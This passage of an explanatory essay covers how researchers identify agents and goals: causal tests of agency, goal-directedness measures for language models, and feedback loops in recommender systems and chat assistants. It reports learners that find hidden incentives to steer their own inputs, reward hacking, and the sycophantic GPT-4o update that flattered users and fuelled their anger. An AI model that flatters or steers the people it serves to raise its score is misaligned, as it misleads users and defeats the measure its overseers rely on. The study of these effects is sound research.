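The verdict also depends on what counts as changing a policy. Kenton and colleagues say that people are easy to classify as agents because we can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. Suppose we tell a person the cheese has moved and she goes left. We could say that she has adopted a new rule, or that she has always followed the rule "go where I was last told the cheese was" and our message was a new observation. A trained language model can respond to such a message in its prompt without further training. Whether it passes the test depends on whether we treat the message as an ordinary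 observation or as the experimenter's way of making it aware that a mechanism has changed. The same choice arises for the person, so it can't be a reason to treat the two differently.

In another example, a learning program controls a delivery robot, but a supervisor can override its commands and often sends the robot back when it tries to take a short cut. If this happens throughout training, the robot will usually do better by learning a rule that takes the supervisor into account. An experimenter could detect this by changing how often the supervisor intervenes, retraining the robot and seeing whether it chooses a different route.

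### When the count of agents comes out wrong

The procedure identifies an agent by its goals, so it has trouble telling apart two agents with the same goal. Kenton and colleagues consider an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to help a human get what she wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot has to infer it from her actions. Because they share the goal of her getting it, all their decisions have terminal arrows from the same utility, and the procedure merges them into one agent.

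Kenton and colleagues accept that this is a mistake. They think the arrows are right and the error comes in the last step, when the procedure assigns decisions to agents. They suggest that a better version might consider what each decision-maker can remember. That seems promising, because a single agent that knew what the human wanted would not need to watch her to find out.

The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a shopkeeper always reports thieves to the police, which affects the thieves but never gets her goods back. If thieves know that she always reports them, fewer steal, so her rule helps her even though no single report does. In a graph with this structure, Kenton and colleagues found that the procedure missed both the decision and the utility of one of the two agents. It detects goals that lie downstream of a decision, but here the shopkeeper's rule influences the thief's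 rule, which in turn influences whether the theft happens. Their second and third assumptions exclude agents that pursue goals this way, although people very often do.

### The choice of variables and the passage of time

The results also depend on which variables the experimenter lists. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading.

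| Variables in the graph | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three are sensible. In the second graph, the thermometer is labelled a decision only because somebody decided to produce that kind of thermometer and the graph leaves out that earlier step. The label doesn't mean that the thermometer is doing the deciding.

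The same thing could happen with the mouse. If it wants cheese only to stop feeling hungry, and hunger isn't on the list, the procedure will identify cheese as its goal. So the experiment can show that the mouse doesn't care about its position for its own sake, but not that cheese is its final goal. This dependence on a frame is more definite than the arbitrary choices Abel and colleagues describe, because we can say exactly what each list leaves out.

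Feedback loops need extra care because the arrows between ordinary variables cannot form a circle. If a room's temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature, we need separate variables for the temperature at noon and the temperature a minute later. Kenton and colleagues draw two rounds of a learner repeatedly choosing between slot machines. The payout in the first round affects the rule for choosing in the second, because the learner has found out something about the machine. They then remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph and merge the two copies of each mechanism. The resulting graph has an arrow from the payout mechanism to the rule for choosing, just as the mouse's graph has an arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule.

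The method allows mechanisms to influence each other in a circle, which is useful when two players keep adapting to each other. But it works most cleanly if the agent acts in one round and learns between rounds. A person tracking a cursor acts and learns at the same time. If somebody reversed the handle halfway through a run, the person would probably begin to adapt within that run, and the experimenter would have to decide where one round ended and the next began.

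### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Do agents need a model of their surroundings to adapt to changes in them? Conant and Ashby asked a similar question about regulators. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that, for almost all tasks of a certain kind, an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of what produces its data. The model is exact if the agent adapts perfectly and approximate if it falls slightly short.

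Their proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that the mouse only has to *guess* where the cheese is, and guesses correctly whenever it can. The experimenter does not know that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. She announces that she will move it to the left with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − m), and the best guess changes from right to left when this falls to a half. That happens when m is 4/9. The experimenter sees the mouse switch at 4/9 and calculates

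0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9

She has learned the probability just by watching when the mouse changed its mind. Richens and Everitt show that with enough such changes, she could recover the whole graph and all its probabilities.

This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, since a constant rule or a pair of wires would not satisfy it. But it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision has no effect on the part of the world that determines its success. It applies to guessing where the cheese is, but not to walking across the ice to get it, because the mouse's choice changes its position. The theorem therefore excludes the feedback loops for which Conant and Ashby wanted their result.

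### Judging from behaviour alone

Kenton and colleagues' experiments are often impractical, so it would be useful to recognise an agent just by watching it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation for this purpose, comparing two kinds of description of a system. A *device* description gives the output that follows each input. An *agent* description specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses the best action for achieving it. The better description is the one that gives the observed behaviour a higher probability, after allowing for how many descriptions of each kind there are.

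If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If we treat the triangle as a device, its next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so about 280 trillion fixed rules are possible. If we treat it as an agent, it has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

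| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its movement well enough. One could also say that it wanted to avoid walls, but this was not among the four goals.

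The result can depend heavily on what the observer allows an agent to do. In one run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. The device description wins easily if agents have to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description wins by an even larger margin if they may occasionally change goals.

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this method. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress, because "it goes right" is already as short as "it wants the cheese". Second, the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock happens to be the best possible size.

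The two tests give different results for some systems even when both work as intended. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They also discuss the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Their test therefore strongly favors describing the network as an agent, while under Kenton and colleagues' test the fixed network would count as an agent only if its training process were included.

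I think both answers are useful because they help with different predictions. Someone playing an ordinary game against the network should assume that it wants to win. But if they change the rules so that the player with *less* territory wins, they should not expect the same network to start giving territory away.

### A goal for every system

Tests based on behaviour have a deeper difficulty. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imagined environment and a goal for which those responses would be the best possible. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" and need not resemble the real one. The system aims to maximise the chance of succeeding at least once.

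McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, there is even an interpretation on which no other behaviour is as good. The observer imagines a world in which any deviation from what the system does makes success permanently impossible. On this interpretation, the clockwork mouse rolls right because it believes that a single step to the left would leave it no chance of success.

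So behaviour alone cannot divide systems into those that could have a goal and those that could not. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for tests like Orseau and colleagues'. A test that prefers short descriptions can meet the challenge, because a goal that lists every correct move is about as long as a mechanical description of the moves, so the test will not favour it. But the test then relies on that preference to decide which systems have goals. McGregor and colleagues say their own framework cannot yet rank one interpretation above another, and suspect the solution may involve limits on what a system can compute or remember.

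A milder form of the same problem affects the mouse experiment. We could say that the real mouse's goal is to go left after a run of trials with cheese on the left, and right after a run with cheese on the right. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals only from the variables on their list.

Even a sensible goal can lead to odd beliefs. McGregor and colleagues imagine a system that needs to succeed at least once in two steps and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the first. If it succeeds, it enters a world where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters a world where only action B would bring success. It can't tell which world it is in, so it should always choose B, which guarantees success overall, while A would leave the chance at 90 per cent. An observer who saw this might conclude that the system believed it was in the second world, although it is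 nine times as likely to be in the first. The system acts as if it has not yet succeeded because that is the only case in which its action matters.

### Systems with no separate agent

Another approach is to stop looking for a separate agent. In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed the idea of an *optimising system*, a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. For example, a program can calculate the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone alters the guess slightly while the program is running, the program still arrives at about 1.414.

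Flint's definition is close to the tests of persistence that Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel applied to the torpedo, and it has the same difficulty with the ball in a bowl. It is attractive because we can apply it without first deciding where the agent ends. For example, a builder and a half-finished house together form an optimising system, as do a tree and the soil around it.

As Kenton and colleagues point out, this leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint also discusses whether we can redirect a system towards a different target, but this doesn't identify the agent either. We can redirect a heating system by turning its dial or by putting a lamp under the sensor, and Kenton and colleagues observe that changing almost any variable in a graph changes the outcome. Their own test is stricter, because it requires the rule for a decision to change in response to what the decision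 would achieve.

### Tests on trained models

Researchers have used Kenton and colleagues' definition more widely than their procedure. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for instance, bases *functional agency* on the definition. This kind of agency depends on what a system does, not on whether it has experiences. Research on trained programs has mostly shifted from whether a program is an agent to how strongly it pursues a goal.

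*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a measure for this, again based on Dennett. The measure is how well a system's behaviour fits what we would expect if the system were pursuing a given utility, and a second version covers cases where the utility is unknown. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) wanted something easier to compute. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is nearly the best one for many *sparse* rewards, which a system gets in only a few situations. They tested this definition in small artificial environments and discussed how to extend it to large language models.

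*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a measure of goal-directedness directly to language models. Each model performs tasks in a simulated world of blocks, such as building the best tower it can. A model might do badly because it can't measure the blocks accurately, or because it can but doesn't. The measure distinguishes these cases by comparing the model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as its abilities allowed.

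Suppose that random choices would produce a tower 20 centimetres high, and that the model's measuring skills are good enough to build one of 60 centimetres. If the model builds a tower of 50 centimetres, it has gained 30 of the possible 40 centimetres over random choices, so it scores 0.75. A less skilled model that could build at most 40 centimetres would score 1 if it reached that height, even though its tower would be lower.

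This measure helps show whether a model is really trying to do what the prompt asks. But the researchers choose the goal when they set the task, and they assume that the model is the agent. A model might score 0.75 because it was careless or because it was also pursuing something else.

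## Recommender systems: when predictions change the people predicted

A *recommender system* is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person. It usually predicts how likely the person is to click on each item and puts the most likely ones at the top. Engineers then use the clicks to train the next version. If the items also change what people like, the system's output affects its later input, creating a feedback loop.

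Suppose someone watches mostly cooking videos in January and mostly angry political videos in June. The system may have steered her there because people who watch such videos are easier to predict. Or it may only have picked the videos she was most likely to click on each day, and her change of taste was a side effect. Or her choices and the system's may have influenced each other until they settled into a pattern that neither was aiming for. Her viewing history could look the same in all three cases.

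### Predictions that influence the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word comes from the philosophy of language. Somebody who says "I apologise" is making an apology rather than describing one. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill the road and make the prediction wrong.

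In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast that people took seriously would change the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the answer that three economists gave in 1954. The argument can be drawn in a square, with the prediction along the bottom from 0 to 1 and the outcome it causes up the side. If the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction, its graph is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must cross or touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. A prediction at that point comes true even though everybody has heard it.

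A recommender system can reach such a point without anyone looking for it. Imagine a site that shows more of one kind of video the more clicks it expects, so that people come to like those videos more. When the system predicts a click rate of p, the true rate is

0.2 + 0.5p

The first version learns from people who have seen no recommendations, so it predicts 0.2. The click rate then rises to 0.3. Engineers retrain the system on the new clicks, and it predicts 0.3, which raises the rate to 0.35. With further retraining, the rate rises to 0.375, then 0.3875, and eventually settles at 0.4. If a news story causes a burst of clicks and the next version predicts 0.8, the rate returns to 0.4 through 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45.

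No part of the loop stores 0.4 as a target, although 0.4 looks like a goal by the persistence test that philosophers applied to the torpedo. The loop reaches 0.4 from any start and returns to it after a disturbance. Once the loop has settled, an engineer could change the system's prediction from 0.4 to 0.3, but a few rounds of training would bring it back, whereas turning a thermostat's dial has a lasting effect. To move the resting point, the engineer would have to change how people respond or how the system learns. If the strength of people's response were 0.6 instead of 0.5, for example, the loop would settle at 0.5.

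Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce contain no evidence against them.

Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can move per unit of change in the model. The curvature of the error, γ, is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β is how strongly the slope of the error responds to a change in the data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. On the video site ε is 0.5, and each round of training halves the distance to 0.4. Suppose instead that the share of drivers who choose a road is 1 minus the share that a navigation app predicts. A prediction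 of 0.5 would come true, but if the app starts at 0.2, retraining makes its prediction alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

### The prediction with the least error

The stable prediction is accurate, but it does not have the smallest error. Count a click as 1 and no click as 0, and call the true click rate q. The average squared error is then

q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty about who will click, which remains even if the prediction is exactly right. The second is the penalty for predicting the wrong rate. With q = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expression simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p.

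| Prediction p | True click rate q | Uncertainty | Penalty for a wrong rate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

A system that accounted for its own influence and minimised squared error would predict 0. That prediction is false, since a fifth of people still click, but it makes clicks rarer and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this model *performatively optimal*.

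Retraining moves in the opposite direction. While the system predicts 0.2, its error is 0.22. A prediction of 0.3 would have had an error of 0.21 on the same data, so the engineers install it, and the error rises to 0.23. Each training run reduces the error on the data already collected but increases the error that follows. So even if we say that every training run aims at a low error, the loop as a whole does not.

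Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of predicting well:

error after the change = error on present data + change in error because people respond

They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. If the system goes from 0.4 to 0, its error on present data rises from 0.24 to 0.40. When people respond, the error falls by 0.20, to 0.20. Ordinary retraining minimizes only the first term, so it would never lead to this change. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the optimum is usually much harder to find than a stable point, because somebody has to learn how people would respond to every model the site might use.

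Steering can also increase the differences between groups of people. Perdomo and colleagues analyse an example with two groups, which we can illustrate with numbers using their formulas. If the system predicts 50 per cent for everybody, 70 per cent of one group click and 30 per cent of the other. For every 10 points that a group's prediction moves from 50, the group's true rate moves 2 points in the same direction. Retraining settles at predictions of 75 and 25 per cent, which are accurate. The model with the least error instead predicts about 83 and 17, which moves the true rates to about 77 and 23. Exaggerating the difference reduces error because it moves both groups' rates further from 50 per cent, where clicks are hardest to predict.

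Most site owners would rather have clicks than low error. If the video site rewarded its system for the number of clicks and the system took its own influence into account, it would predict 1 and raise the click rate to 0.7. The people and their responses are the same as before, so the increase from 0.4 to 0.7 is due to the system's objective and its ability to account for its influence. This increase is much better evidence of a goal than the drift itself.

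### What the record of clicks cannot show

Once the loop has settled, the system predicts 0.4 and 40 per cent of people click. The record would be identical if people clicked 40 per cent of the time regardless of the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this problem extends beyond the example, since predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a system has no effect on people's behaviour.

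The remedy that worked for the bicycle and the cursor also works here. If the site predicts 0.6 for some people chosen at random, and shows them videos accordingly, their click rate will be 0.5. The difference between 0.4 and 0.5 gives the strength of the influence. *Performative Power* (2022) uses this idea to measure how much a platform could change what its viewers watch, or what its creators make, by its choice of algorithm. On the video site, that choice could bring the click rate as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.7. Like empowerment, the measure is of what could be done from a position in the loop, so a platform can have a lot of this power without using it.

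Outside events complicate the comparison. Shifts in real data are rarely due to the system alone, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) mixes the response to the model with drift from elsewhere. Suppose that an election pulls people towards political videos, and the click rate becomes the average of the earlier response to the system and a fixed 0.8. Retraining then settles at about 0.67. The rise from 0.4 is due partly to the election and partly to the system, which adds to the election's effect.

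The basic theory also assumes that past models have no lasting effect on people. Under this assumption, deploying the same model always produces the same data, so if the site went back to January's system, its users would go back to January's tastes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the more realistic case in which the data depend on every model people have encountered so far, using music platforms as an example.

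Even a careful site may draw the wrong conclusions from its users' behavior. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model's success with present users carries over to the wider public when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, present users make the predictions come true while the public does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

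### When does a learner discover that influence pays?

A system that can steer people will not necessarily do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what determines whether it does in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a program's inputs that the program itself causes. A program has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. They call the incentive *hidden* if the program learns to behave as though the incentive were absent.

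The first test is a prediction problem so simple that a program able to find the incentive almost certainly will. At each step, the program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number every time would add about 0.25 to the average squared error on that number and remove 1 from the error on the second. The program would therefore reduce its total error by about 0.75 by changing the task instead of solving it as intended.

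An ordinary learner does not learn this, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, and the benefit arrives one step later, with nothing to connect it to the prediction that caused it. Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop*, a second learning process that acts on the first. They used population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and, at regular intervals, the worst fifth receive copies of the best fifth's settings. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower errors later, so their settings spread. Nobody had changed the measure of success, but with large populations the learners often failed the test.

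In the second test, a program plays against its past self, choosing at each step to cooperate or defect. Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the present reward, so they should always defect. Learners without an outer loop did, but many cooperated when population-based training served as the outer loop. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

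Learners cooperated even when the copying took place after every step, so a longer view of the future cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now benefiting, so its current score tends to be high. They supported this with a learner that had no outer loop. It kept a running average of the reward for each action and mostly repeated its previous action. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An outer loop is therefore one way to reveal the incentive, but leaving it out does not guarantee safety.

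The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners around several copies of the environment. A learner that makes its surroundings easier to predict moves on at the next step, and another learner gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except that some small populations with frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method relies on a delay between a learner's action and its benefit. On the video site, people respond to the current prediction, so a learner would gain from steering them before it could be moved.

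Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article at the top increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Recommenders with an outer loop became accurate sooner, and they changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, those with the outer loop caused more change at the same accuracy, but below 60 per cent they caused less. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

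The simulation shows that the amount of drift in tastes depends on how the programs learn as well as on what they are scored on. It is not evidence that real tastes drift, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift in. How the programs learn also affects which part has the goal. If predicting more than 0.5 no longer made the other number easier to predict, the population would stop doing it, while an ordinary learner would carry on. By the causal definition of an agent, the agent pursuing influence in these tests is the learners together with the process that copies them. A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is, in effect, running an outer loop by hand.

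### A safeguard that depends on where the model came from

If rewarding clicks gives a recommender an incentive to change its users, its designers could instead reward something those changes don't affect. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender not on a user's actual clicks but on the clicks *predicted* by a model of her opinions before she sees the recommendation. The recommendation may still change her opinions, but the change doesn't affect the score. A causal graph of this design has no path from the recommendation through her new opinions to the score, so Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system had no incentive to influence her.

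Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later found a gap in this argument. The graph does not show where the model of the user came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, as they commonly do, it already reflects how people react to what they see.

Suppose that angry videos make people want more angry videos. Some of the people in the old data had already changed in this way, so a model fitted to their clicks will predict many clicks for angry videos, and a system scored on those predictions will recommend them. If angry videos had put people off instead, the model would have predicted fewer clicks, and the system would have recommended something else. When we add the mechanism variables, one arrow connects people's reactions to the videos with the scoring rule, and a second runs from the scoring rule to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing people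 in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its recommendations change them.

That interpretation may be a little strong. Changing *this* user's opinions still doesn't raise the system's score, which depends only on what the model predicted for her beforehand. If she reacted differently from everyone before her, the policy would stay the same until somebody fitted a new model. The system adapts through collecting clicks and refitting the model, so the larger loop that includes those steps is a better candidate for the agent than the recommender. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives based on such a graph can be trusted only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. So whichever is the agent, a designer who wants the safeguard to work would have to obtain the user model in a way that doesn't depend on how people react to recommendations.

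### Experiments on real platforms

Outside researchers rarely know how a platform trains its system, but they can change what people see. The social network X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice for an experiment in summer 2023. They paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

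In an audit of the feeds, several hundred of the experiment's participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological one. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less likely to appear there, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more likely. Differences between people cannot explain these figures, because the extension recorded both feeds for the same person at the same time. But the algorithmic feed depends on what each person has done before, so the audit cannot separate the algorithm from its users' influence on it.

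The experiment assigned users to feeds at random. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, even though that half of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

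The accounts that people followed suggest why. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts by conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. The algorithm does not choose the posts in a chronological feed, so this difference came from whom the users had chosen to follow. Because users were randomly assigned to settings, the study shows that the algorithm had changed those choices. It is therefore hard to say whether the algorithm or the user is responsible for the new feed.

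It also helps to explain why an earlier experiment had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. If people keep following the accounts that an algorithm led them to, switching it off does not undo its influence. The basic theory of performative prediction, in which people have no memory, would wrongly predict that they return to their earlier views.

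The asymmetry might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who accepted the default. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could still be responsible. Assigning new users to a feed at random and switching half of them later would remove most of this doubt.

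The experiments conflict more directly over *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards the other political party. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on it from switching the algorithm on or off. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect, in an experiment on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or undemocratic attitudes, and rearranged the feed as the person opened it. After three days without changes, some participants saw fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more.

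| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger reported while scrolling, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Both results could be right. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of content, almost removing it for one group. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds as X provided them, and the shares of political posts differed little, at about 47 and 50 per cent. Hostile posts may affect people's feelings even if X's algorithm didn't change the supply enough for the effect to be detectable in a survey. Piccardi and colleagues also found only small effects on warmth, with intervals that nearly reach zero, and measured them the day after one week of altered feeds. The changes in anger did not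 show up in the survey after the experiment.

Neither experiment reveals much about how far a feed reflects what people already liked. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a large-scale experiment in which some users received average content from the platform's whole library instead of personalised recommendations. The share of toxic posts among those they viewed fell for people whose feeds had contained many and rose for people whose feeds had contained few. If a tenth of the library were toxic, for example, average content would reduce exposure for someone whose feed was 30 per cent toxic but increase it for someone whose feed was 2 per cent toxic. So personalisation had been showing some users fewer toxic posts and others more. The heavily exposed users may not always have wanted these posts, because the system based its recommendations on their past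 behaviour, which was partly a response to earlier recommendations.

Testing whether a platform's system changes people *because* doing so raises its score would require changing how it is scored. An experimenter could train one version as usual and score another only on people it had never served before, so that changing somebody's taste could not improve its later results. If both versions caused the same drift, the drift would be a side effect. Only the platforms could easily run such an experiment, but Piccardi and colleagues recorded how much people used X. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts made no statistically significant difference to how long they spent there or how often they liked and shared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Choosing posts to increase engagement would therefore have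 favoured politics but given little reason to prefer hostility. Any hostility the feed produced therefore looks more like a side effect than a goal, although a week may be too short for a change in people's feelings to affect how much they use the site.

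## Chat assistants that learn from users' reactions

Chat assistants often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The buttons users press and the messages they write next can change the assistant's later behaviour through two feedback loops that run at very different speeds.

In the slow loop, the company collects ratings and uses them the next time it trains the language model. Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In the fast loop, the weights stay the same, but the model reads the results of its earlier outputs, such as a score or an annoyed reply, and writes something different because of them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Reward hacking can happen during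 training or later, while the weights stay fixed.

If an assistant begins to praise everything a user writes, either loop could be the cause. The user can test this by starting a new conversation, which clears the history but doesn't change the weights. If the praise stops, the fast loop was probably the cause. If it continues, the cause is more likely to be in the weights, unless the assistant keeps a memory between conversations.

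### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its assistant ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Four days later it began to withdraw the update. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

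OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies to prompts, rating the replies and making highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

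A small example shows how this can happen without anybody rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of a main signal and users' ratings. (Neither account gives OpenAI's real figures.)

| Reply | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

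Training switches from favouring candour to favouring flattery once the ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though the main signal always scores the candid reply higher.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted them over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

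The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just made part of the reward. The test would still have come out well if training had only made people press thumbs-up more often. OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

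By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday the company began to restore the previous model, which took about a day.

### Who wanted to please the users?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Under this definition, the model has the goal of pleasing users, but that goal could instead belong to the reward or to the company that chose what to measure.

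An experiment at Meta helps to separate these because the researchers changed only the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a separate model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant, each with a different weight on this prediction in the reward.

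In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts to the version with a moderate weight on hearts than to the version with no such weight, and 28 per cent more to the version with a heavy weight. The replies became more bubbly. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart as they close a conversation. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

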